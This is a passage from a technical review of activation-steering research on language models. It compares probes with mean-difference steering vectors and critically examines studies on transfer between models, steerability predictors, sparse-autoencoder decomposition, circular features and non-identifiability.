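| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

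With matched texts, the sentiment gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also became much worse at steering sentiment. With the original texts, the best sentiment probes had steered about as well as the mean difference, so the choice between them could have seemed unimportant. Matching was an imperfect control because it also shortened the texts used to build the sentiment directions.

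Truthfulness in Gemma is an exception of the opposite kind. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ steered better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect. The best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. This order along the family is the safest conclusion, since the mean difference may not steer better than every probe.

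Sadeghi and Becker list other limits. They measured answer margins and word probabilities, not generated text, and measured the side effect only on the next token of neutral sentences. They built the truthfulness directions from some questions in a dataset and tested them on other questions in the same dataset, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of truth. Their closed-form directions can also differ from those of a trained logistic-regression probe.

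### Moving directions between models

A probe and a steering vector also need different treatment when we move them to another model. Suppose we can approximate model B's activations from model A's as

h_B ≈ Mh_A + b.

Yao and colleagues' distinction between displacements and probes applies here too. If the matrix M maps model A's activations to model B's, a steering vector v in A becomes Mv in B. To transfer a probe w, we need to express A's activations in terms of B's, so if N is the matrix of the reverse map, from B to A, the probe becomes Nᵀw.

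Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text and tested all six ordered pairs of their models for both concepts. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases. When the probes were transferred with the rule for steering vectors, they were close to chance in every transfer into Gemma.

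It is less clear that models agree more about reading a concept than about changing it. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe scoring near 1 can lose much of its separation with little change in its score. The probes kept 65–79% of their separation, and by that measure they beat the steering vectors in nine cases instead of 11. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set beforehand.

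### Earlier results on truth, and a test on birth years

Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that the mean difference often steers better than a logistic-regression probe. They built truth directions from simple statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, then added or subtracted these directions while Llama 2 judged whether translations of Spanish words were correct. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse.

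The advantage of the mean difference over logistic regression depends strongly on the model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, directions computed from the city statements with the mean difference scored 0.77 for turning false to true and 0.90 for turning true to false, while those computed with logistic regression scored only 0.13 and 0.19. The two methods were much closer in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the mean difference scored 0.58 and 0.89 and logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99.

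Marks and Tegmark's scaling of the vectors also favoured the mean difference. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score, on that vector's own probe, as the average true statement. In the two-coordinate example, this rule gives the full mean difference, with a length of 2.24, but gives the discriminant a vector of (0.15, 1.23), with a length of 1.24. In general, the length of the probe's vector is the length of the mean difference multiplied by their cosine similarity. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the two at equal side effect, the probe's vector could be longer than the mean difference, and for truthfulness the gap usually remained, so length can't be the whole explanation.

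The two papers seem to disagree about detection. Marks and Tegmark found that the mean difference classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression in the larger Llama models, whereas Sadeghi and Becker found it clearly worse than the best probe. The disagreement probably comes from the test texts. Marks and Tegmark mostly tested on kinds of statements absent from training, where correcting for the training set's covariance may not help. When the training and test statements came from the same set, they did apply this correction, which turns the mean difference into the Fisher discriminant.

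They also built a direction from likely and unlikely text unrelated to truth. It did not reliably distinguish true statements from false ones across their datasets, but its mean difference still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the Spanish test, true statements also tended to be more probable, so the model may have responded to a statement's plausibility.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show one way in which a probe can detect well and steer badly. They used ridge regression, which fits a linear prediction with a penalty on large weights. For a concept that is either present or absent, ridge regression gives exactly the directions w_λ. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

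covariance with the concept / (variance + penalty).

Suppose one component has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 with the concept, while a useful component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 10 and the second gets 0.25. A penalty of 0.1 reduces these weights to about 0.01 and 0.24.

They tested this on the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B. For each direction, they replaced one person's component with another's and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. Without a penalty, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalty reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of DAS, which optimises for the intervention directly. Larger penalties increased the error again. Their result agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's on the main point, and also suggests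 that, as the penalty increases, the best direction can come before the mean difference.

Testing the probe on new data would have revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose sharply, but not in the same study's small transformer, where the unpenalised probe predicted well on unseen sequences but steering with it had almost no effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes another remedy, which limits the probe to directions that strongly affect later computation. This improved steering, often to about the level of the mean difference, and largely preserved detection.

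### The causal inner product

These experiments may seem to conflict with the proof by Park and colleagues that reading and steering match at the end of the network under a suitable inner product. To construct the matching directions, take pairs of words that differ in one concept, subtract the unembedding vectors within each pair, and call the average difference g. Each logit is a dot product with an unembedding vector, so the dot product of g with an activation gives the average logit difference between the paired words. In other words, g is a probe. The matching steering vector is C⁻¹g, where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. As *Concepts Whisper* (2026) writes it, the causal inner product of two vectors u and v is

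uᵀC⁻¹v.

If C had variances of 4 and 0.25 and g were (2, 1), the probe would be (2, 1) and the steering vector (0.5, 4). These are the two directions from the first example with their roles reversed. The roles reverse because g is a difference between weights that read activations, while Δμ is a difference between activations.

The results therefore don't conflict. The formula implies that a probe and its matching steering vector usually point in different directions when compared by the ordinary dot product, which Sadeghi and Becker used. They also worked in the middle layers, which the proof doesn't cover. Their results are evidence only against adding the probe's direction without converting it first.

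Some of the evidence for the causal inner product is also open to doubt. Under this inner product, the directions for concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular, and the measured directions appear to be. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on LessWrong, reports that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

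### The evidence from GPT-2

The closest test in GPT-2 small concerns verb forms. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, steered the model toward forms such as "runs" instead of "run" and measured how much this disturbed its predictions of unrelated words. Their method takes q, the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, and a matrix G that records how much small changes to the activation alter the next-token predictions. For a small step δ, the KL divergence is about

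½ δᵀGδ.

The step that raises the score by a given amount with the least divergence is proportional to G⁻¹q. Suppose q is (1, 1) and G has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding either (0.5, 0.5) or (0.2, 0.8) raises the score by 1, but the first step produces a divergence of 0.625 and the second only 0.4. The second produces less because it mostly changes the second coordinate, which affects the predictions less than the first.

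Every method was adjusted to produce the same change in the verb form at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11. In the median case, steering along q caused 1.30 times as much divergence on unrelated words as FishBack did. The mean difference caused 1.42 times as much, ITI, which uses probes of attention heads, 2.01 times, and activation addition, the method behind the wedding vector, 6.52 times. The mean difference seems to have disturbed GPT-2 small less than ITI did, but the comparison is indirect. The medians come from slightly different sets of cases, and ITI differs from the mean difference in more than its direction.

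*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested whether sparse-autoencoder features that match a concept in GPT-2 small also have a causal effect on it. Only seven of 83 concepts had a good enough match, and one of those seven features was inert. The estimated effects of the other six were too uncertain to show a clear relationship between matching a concept and changing the output. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered all four sizes of GPT-2 with vectors transferred from other models, which addresses only the steering half of Sadeghi and Becker's comparison.

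No one seems to have compared detection and steering across the whole family of directions for sentiment or topic. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the mean difference and logistic regression gave almost identical sentiment directions, so steering with both there could hardly have shown a difference. The topic vectors in GPT-2-XL mostly came from single contrast pairs, which can't be used to estimate the covariance within a class.

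The missing test would be easy to run on GPT-2 small. A thousand labelled reviews are enough to make a 768-dimensional covariance matrix invertible, so the direction at λ = 0 would be a true, though noisy, Fisher discriminant. The probe should use the same prompts as the steering experiment, because using different texts for the two produced much of the apparent gain from intermediate sentiment directions in the newer models.

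## Which concepts and inputs a single direction fails to capture

The direction that steers best on average may still do nothing for some prompts and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. Existing tests of GPT-2 provide little evidence of this, because the main steering experiments on sentiment and weddings mostly used a single prompt. Most evidence on how much the effect of steering varies across inputs and concepts comes from newer chat models.

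### Averages that hide reversed inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a chat model's persona or attitudes, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they computed

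m = (logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (logit of the other answer)

at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. They call the slope of this line steerability. A slope of 2 means that raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by e², or 7.4.

A vector with a slope of 0.8 on each of ten questions has the same average slope as one with a slope of 2 on six questions and −1 on the other four, but the second vector pushes the model the wrong way on those four. Tan and colleagues found such reversals for every behaviour, and in several datasets they affected almost half the inputs.

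About half the slopes can be negative for two different reasons. A vector with no real effect would produce small slopes of both signs. But in some of the least steerable datasets, the slopes formed two separate clusters. In some of these, one cluster was below zero, so the vector had the intended effect on one group of questions and the opposite effect on another.

Part of the split arises because the answer that shows the behaviour in the persona datasets is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the slope through its effect on the behaviour, but also pushes the model toward "Yes" by 1.5. The slope is then 2 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and −1 when "No" does. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.5, so the vector appears to work even though it makes the behaviour less likely on half the questions.

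Tan and colleagues balanced the answers in the training data, but the bias remained, so balancing the prompts isn't enough to remove it. The bias also varied between datasets. Steering toward accepting correction worked better when the intended answer was B, while steering toward self-awareness worked better when it was A. In many datasets, such biases left most of the variation between questions unexplained.

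They also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions tended to remain so, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a practical limitation, since people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

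Largely the same datasets were steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that some concepts are hard to steer in many models, but we can't infer a ranking for GPT-2 because the datasets concern the attitudes of an AI assistant, which GPT-2 was never trained to be, and GPT-2 small can't handle the multiple-choice format.

The same measurement can be used in the sentiment protocol. For each of the 200 neutral test openings, we could record the average logit of some positive words minus that of some negative words at seven coefficients, and fit a slope. This needs no sampled text, so sampling noise can't cause a reversed slope. We should then report the share of openings with reversed slopes next to the average.

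### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun used 36 of these behaviour datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat to look for signs, in the training activations alone, that a vector would be reliable, and found two. Vectors were more reliable when the differences from individual contrast pairs pointed in similar directions, which Braun measured by their cosine similarity with the steering vector, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the mean difference.

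Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and datasets that were steerable with vectors from one type of prompt tended to be steerable with vectors from the others.

Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This may be right, but low agreement between pairs doesn't establish it. The pair differences would also agree poorly if the behaviour were perfectly linear and every pair contained exactly the same shift toward it, plus a lot of unrelated variation.

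Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖Δμ‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones),

where Δμ is the mean difference and the total variance is the sum over all coordinates. In the two-coordinate example from the comparison of probes and steering vectors, Δμ was (2, 1) and each class had variances of 4 and 0.25, so the ratio is 5/8.5, or 0.59. If we add 100 coordinates of variance 1 in which the classes don't differ, the separation along Δμ stays the same but the ratio drops to 5/208.5, or 0.024.

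Within each model, this ratio had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability, measured as a slope in the same way as before. The average agreement between pair differences did almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. Each data point was one dataset at one layer, so the points are far from independent. Adjusting for differences between datasets left a correlation of 0.74, which means that a given dataset also tends to steer better at the layers where it separates better. (The rank correlation was lower, at 0.56.)

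Why the ratio predicts steering is less clear. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that it measures how well the mean difference recovers the true direction. In artificial data with a known direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that recovery. But this nearly follows from arithmetic. With n independent texts per class, the earlier formula for the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the true direction becomes

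1 / √(1 + 1/(n · SNR)).

For n = 500, a ratio of 0.02 gives 0.95 and a ratio of 0.2 gives 0.995, so better recovery can explain large differences in steering only if some ratios are very small.

The vector's length may also explain why the ratio and the slope rise together. A multiplier of 1 adds the whole mean difference, so without rescaling, a larger Δμ raises both. A high ratio also doesn't rule out confounds, which can separate the classes just as well as the behaviour does.

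### A study that found no relation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict these results. They steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours and found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering success. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the small sample can't explain the gap between this result and a correlation of 0.7. The gap must come from differences in what each study measured.

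| Study | Separation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Braun | Agreement between pairs; distance between classes along the mean difference, relative to their spread | Reliability on two-choice questions |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Squared length of the mean difference, divided by the variance | Change in the logit difference per unit of coefficient |
| Bas and Novak | Difference between positive and negative examples, not divided by the variance | Trait score that GPT-4.1 gave to free text |

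Bas and Novak describe their separation measure in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores. In neither case did they divide it by the spread within each class, which matters because a longer difference vector can be a much worse one. In the earlier example of averaging contrast pairs in GPT-2 small, the mean difference has a length of about 15.1 with one pair and 6.2 with a hundred, but most of the longer vector is noise.

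Bas and Novak found that as they added examples, the raw difference shrank but steering improved. We would expect this if noise inflates the raw difference, though they take it as further evidence that separation doesn't predict steering success.

They also measure success by the score after steering, whereas the others measured the change in score. If a model is already agreeable, steering it toward agreeableness might only raise its score from 85 to 90. That would still rank above a pirate vector that raises the score from 5 to 60, even though the pirate vector has a much larger effect.

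The results therefore don't conflict, but nobody has shown that the signal-to-noise ratio predicts success in free text. One could test this directly by computing the ratio for the 50 behaviours and comparing it with the change in trait score.

The same experiment suggests which concepts are hard to steer. The table shows average trait scores, out of 100, for four of the five categories.

| Category | Steered Llama | Prompted Llama |
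|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak infer that a vector can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible and fits the failure of vectors to give GPT-2-XL a rule or a usable command of French. But elsewhere they report that persona types reached some of the highest peak scores and that personality traits peaked lower, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Steering also roughly halved the relevance of the answers, from about 80 to 44, which is a serious drawback even where it succeeded.

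### A thousand concepts at once

With 50 concepts, one unusual category can determine the result. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of every pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story had a partner on the opposite side that began from the same situation, so the two differed mainly in the concept. The two million stories cost roughly $500 in total.

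In the three models tested, separating new stories took fewer examples than estimating a consistent direction. Vectors built from eight stories per side separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors built from different sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine similarity between vectors was 0.91 to 0.93.

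This growth in agreement looks like the result of noise averaging out. If two vectors from eight stories have a similarity of 0.43, and the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of stories, the similarity at 128 stories should be 0.92.

To check the vectors on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked 128,000 conversations and 128,000 web passages by their projections, then used a language model to judge the top 128 for each side of each pair. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model, and about 99% had at least 16 in one of the two collections. This test is lenient, since 16 correct out of 128 would be poor precision, and it does not measure how many examples the vectors missed.

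They then steered 1,035 of the pairs in chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair, they used 24 neutral prompts on a related theme and added the vector at every generated token, testing both signs. The scoring was much the same as in AxBench, on a scale from 0 to 2. At the best layer and strength for each model, the average scores were 1.24, 1.27 and 1.18.

These scores are far above the 0.239 that Wu and colleagues reported for the mean difference, partly because the tasks differ. AxBench used ordinary instructions, so the model had to bring in an unrelated concept. Here the prompts already concerned the vector's theme. For example, one asked whether people can change their economic circumstances, and the vector pushed the answer toward resilience or helplessness. An unsteered answer might well lean toward one side, so we would need its score to know how much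 the vector added.

Scherbakov and colleagues chose one layer and strength per model for all the concepts, so tuning for individual concepts didn't inflate the averages. They report that the vectors steered almost every pair. This is the best evidence that mean differences work for many concepts in models of this size, at least when the stories are well matched and the prompt can continue toward either side of the pair. But an average over prompts and both signs can hide failures on some of them, including inputs where steering has the opposite effect.

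### Taking a steering vector apart

When a vector fails on some inputs, it may be a mixture of several directions, only some of them relevant. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to check. Its learned directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on are called features, and it rebuilds an activation x in two steps:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · x + bⱼ)

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vector eⱼ and the number bⱼ determine how active feature j is, and c is a constant vector. Training minimizes the copy's error plus a penalty for using many features at once. The result has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, but training finds the directions without anyone naming the concepts. A public set of autoencoders covers every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

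Conmy and Nanda used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2-XL to study Turner and colleagues' steering vectors. It had 131,072 features, of which about 60 were active at a time. When they ran the prompt "Anger" through it, the most active feature on the second token clearly represented anger, although it supplied only 16% of the total activity. Adding this one feature at the word "think" produced more completions with angry words than the original vector did, for the same damage to the model's predictions, so most of the original vector was apparently unnecessary.

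For the wedding vector, Conmy and Nanda kept only the interpretable features from "I talk about weddings constantly", and the resulting vector steered worse than the full one. Steering improved drastically when they also subtracted a few features that were active on the final word of the negative prompt. They could interpret those features but couldn't explain why subtracting them helped so much.

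They had clearer success when they projected out two of the vector's features, which represented the spaces that Turner and colleagues had used to pad the shorter prompt. This improved the trade-off between wedding words and damage, and it removed the stray double spaces from the steered text. So at least part of the vector was an artefact of padding, which is direct evidence in GPT-2-XL of the confound that prompts of unequal length should produce.

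Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that the features a sparse autoencoder finds in a steering vector can be almost meaningless. They decomposed a vector for accepting correction in Gemma 2 2B and a vector of zeros. The most active feature had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector. The next most active had 36.3 and 35.9.

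The constants bⱼ cause this. Suppose the offset that all activations share gives every ordinary activation a projection of −5 on some eⱼ. Training sets bⱼ to 5, so the feature is normally at zero. Subtracting two activations to get a steering vector removes the offset, so the vector's projection is about 0. Adding bⱼ then switches the feature on at 5. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because scaling a projection of zero leaves it at zero.

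The autoencoder also can't represent the negative parts of a steering vector. The vector subtracts whatever was present in the negative prompts, so features that are more active on those prompts have negative values in it. In the Gemma experiment, these made up 51.2% of the features active on either kind of prompt. The autoencoder can't assign negative values, so it sets these features to zero. It may also assign a positive value to a different feature that points in roughly the opposite direction. One feature that was active on the negative prompts had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on either kind, and the decomposition wrongly included this second feature as part of the vector.

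Both problems follow from the formula and the subtraction, so they should also affect GPT-2, whose activations share a large offset. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two activations separately and subtracting the results, which keeps the negative amounts and gives the autoencoder only the kind of input it was trained on. Conmy and Nanda had already tried this with the wedding prompts. The resulting vector was notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones, so the method is usable but does not fully reproduce the original vector. The objection does not apply to their anger result, because they decomposed the activation for "Anger" rather than its difference from "Calm".

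### Days of the week

Some concepts need more than one dimension, however cleanly we isolate them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such concepts using the public autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They grouped features with similar directions into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and looked for shapes that can't be split either into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. At layer 7, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order.

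A single direction can't fully capture concepts arranged in a circle. If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Both project to 0.62 on Monday's direction, so the projection doesn't distinguish them. Steering has a similar problem. "Tuesday" minus "Monday" is (−0.38, 0.78), and adding this vector to Monday moves it one day forward. Adding the same vector to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, one day earlier.

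A vector can still turn one particular day into another, but no single vector represents the relation "the next day", because the required step depends on the starting day. Testing such a vector on many days would produce the same mixture of successes and reversals that Tan and colleagues found for other concepts, although nobody has shown that their reversals have this cause.

The circle of days of the week can be read from GPT-2 small's activations, but we don't know whether the model uses it. Engels and colleagues asked GPT-2 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. It answered 8 of 49 correctly, and guessing would get 7 right on average. They therefore ran the causal tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which each answered about 30 correctly. In early layers of these models, they moved the position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation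 to its average. This changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, since "very late on Monday" lay slightly toward Tuesday in Mistral. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

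They conclude that the circle of days consists of seven separate states. When they steered around it from layer 2, later activations barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. GPT-2-XL showed the same sevenfold pattern mostly for movement around the circle, while Llama and Mistral also showed it for pushes in other directions. Part of the pattern comes from the logits of the day names, so the evidence for separate internal states is only suggestive.

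Because of such steps, doubling a steering coefficient can have no effect or a large one, depending on whether it moves the activation across a boundary. A straight line fitted to results at seven coefficients would describe this pattern poorly. GPT-2 small may behave similarly, since its average response to added vectors is nearly flat at low strengths and then rises.

The experiment also supports using matched prompts. In web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from their centre. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The typical distance fell to 0.23 times the radius, because the preceding text had mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. Subtracting the activations for two versions of a sentence that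 differ only in the day cancels that shift.

### Steering with a subspace

If a concept occupies several dimensions, we can try to steer with all of them. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replace the steering vector with a matrix called a conceptor, an idea from earlier work on recurrent networks. From the activations x of texts about a concept, they compute R, the average of xxᵀ, and then

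C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

Multiplying an activation by C scales its component along each principal direction of R by σ/(σ + α⁻²), where σ is the average squared projection on that direction. With α = 1, C keeps 80% of the component along a direction with σ = 4 and 20% along one with σ = 0.25. C therefore mostly preserves the directions in which these texts have large components and weakens the rest. A larger α keeps more of each component.

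One study built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression in two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen 2.5 model, using 100 contrast pairs for each concept. For sentiment in the Gemma models, the top ten directions of the activation correlation matrix contained at least 95% of the mean difference's squared length when the matrix was computed from both positive and negative texts, but only about 10% when it was computed from one kind. The pattern was weaker in the Qwen model.

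Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues infer that a conceptor can do anything a steering vector can, and more, but the first half of that claim doesn't follow. R pools the positive and negative texts without using their labels, so swapping the labels gives the same matrix, and the matrix alone can't identify which end is positive. It can make an answer more concerned with sentiment, as in the paper's opening example, but choosing between positive and negative requires something further, such as the mean difference. The 95% also doesn't show that the other nine directions concern sentiment, since they could represent the length or subject of the sentences.

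The practical advantage of conceptors is that they produced degenerate text less often, in 13% of outputs compared with 58% for methods that add a vector. They also matched or beat those methods at layers where the concept seemed to occupy several dimensions. A weaker intervention would also produce less degenerate text, so the comparison is most informative where both approaches affected the concept equally.

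The average of the scaling factors also helped to identify layers where a concept is readable, though these may not be the best layers for steering. Across layers, the average usually had a correlation above 0.8 with the accuracy of a separately trained sentiment probe, but it failed on one depression dataset where the probes themselves were close to chance.

No one seems to have tested pooled conceptors on GPT-2, and existing results give only modest reason to expect them to help with sentiment there. Extra dimensions did not help DAS with a new kind of prompt in GPT-2 small. But swapping the sentiment direction in the film-review circuit flipped far fewer answers than swapping every dimension did. If a few extra directions account for that gap, a subspace built from varied reviews should close much of it, and a subspace of the same size built from shuffled labels or unrelated texts should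 not.

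## Why a working vector need not be the model's own representation

Even if a sentiment vector steers GPT-2 on every opening we try and beats every control, GPT-2 may not use that vector itself, because vectors that point in quite different directions can have the same effect. LayerNorm makes the effect exactly the same for one family of vectors.

### A direction that GPT-2 always ignores

LayerNorm starts by subtracting the average of the coordinates. If we add the same number k to every coordinate of the residual stream, the average also rises by k, so the subtraction removes the change. For example, the activation (4, 0, 2, 2) has an average of 2 and (14, 10, 12, 12) has an average of 12, but both become (2, −2, 0, 0). *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) proves that the subtraction removes exactly the component along the all-ones vector, (1, 1, …,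 1). Every attention layer, every feed-forward layer and the unembedding in GPT-2 takes its input from the stream through LayerNorm. The added k therefore stays in the stream to the end but doesn't change the model's output probabilities.

Adding the same constant to every coordinate of a steering vector v does not change its effect at any layer or coefficient, but it can greatly change the vector's direction. In GPT-2 small, the all-ones vector has length √768, or about 27.7. If v has length 10 and is perpendicular to the all-ones vector, adding 1 to every coordinate gives a vector whose cosine similarity with v is only 0.34.

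This ambiguity involves only one of 768 dimensions and is easy to remove by subtracting each vector's average from its entries before comparing vectors. The problem would be much more serious if GPT-2 ignored hundreds of directions.

### Whether models ignore most directions

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that models do ignore most directions. For a small coefficient α, adding αv to an activation h changes the logits o by approximately αJv:

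o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The Jacobian matrix J contains the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then adding v + u steers the model just as adding the steering vector v does. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that one can't identify a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents a concept.

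They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with vectors for sentiment and four other traits. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector, then compared the texts generated with and without the addition on 100 prompts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Across ten random additions per trait, d averaged between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait in both models.

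They also compared each mean-difference vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the two vectors' scores never differed by a d of more than about 0.25 in either direction. The two sentiment vectors in Llama had a similarity of −0.54 (an angle of 123 degrees), yet their scores differed by a d of only 0.19.

The paper's case that a large space of directions has no effect on the output is weak. Its example has three coordinates and two outputs, so at least one direction must have no effect. But language models have far more outputs than coordinates. GPT-2 small computes 50,257 logits from 768 coordinates, so every direction except the all-ones one could affect the logits.

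Venkatesh and Kurapath concede this point about the maximum but argue that J responds to far fewer directions in practice, about 60 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. They got these numbers from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, which shows where activations vary and not what later layers respond to. Activations from 200 prompts can vary around their average in at most 199 dimensions. At least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would therefore have counted as ignored, whatever the model did with them. (The ignored shares that the paper prints, 94% and 86%, match a width of 1,000 instead of the models' real widths.)

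In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) checked the weights of GPT-2 small. In the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0), they found no direction that all the later weight matrices filter out, apart from the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm removes before those matrices act. Some directions may still have very weak effects. Checking the unembedding alone isn't enough to show that a direction has no effect, because the confidence neurons that Baroni and colleagues studied write to directions that the unembedding filters out and still affect the output.

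The random additions were also short, all of length one, and the paper doesn't state the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector had length 10, such an addition would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and the text would hardly change even if every direction affected the model's output.

An appendix reports a better test, in which the added vectors are as long as the steering vector. If the model were insensitive to them, the logits would barely move, but the additions moved the logits 85–105% as far as steering did in Qwen and 54–84% as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further still, but simple geometry predicts this. If steering moves the logits by a distance a, and adding an unrelated vector moves them by b at right angles, then replacing the steering vector with the unrelated one moves them by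 √(a² + b²). When a and b are equal, adding the vector moves the logits 0.71 times as far as replacing does, and the ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

Two vectors will also score alike if neither has any effect. The paper says that its vectors reliably change behaviour but gives no figures for the gain over unsteered text. This matters most for the two sentiment vectors in Llama. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same method could have produced the opposite of the second vector, which has a similarity of +0.54 to the first. Running the second vector with both signs would show whether it steers sentiment at all. If it does, one sign should make the text more positive and the other more negative.

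A small d doesn't establish equivalence either. With 100 prompts per condition, d has a standard error of about 0.14 if we treat the two sets of texts as independent, so an observed d of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.47. Noise alone would give two identical vectors an average absolute d of about 0.11, close to the reported averages of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

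To show equivalence, the whole confidence interval should fall within limits that are small compared with the effect of steering. If steering raises positive sentiment by a d of 0.3 and the limit is 0.2, a vector that had lost two thirds of that effect would still count as equivalent. In another test in the paper, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the high variance of the classifiers' scores. But d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make it smaller.

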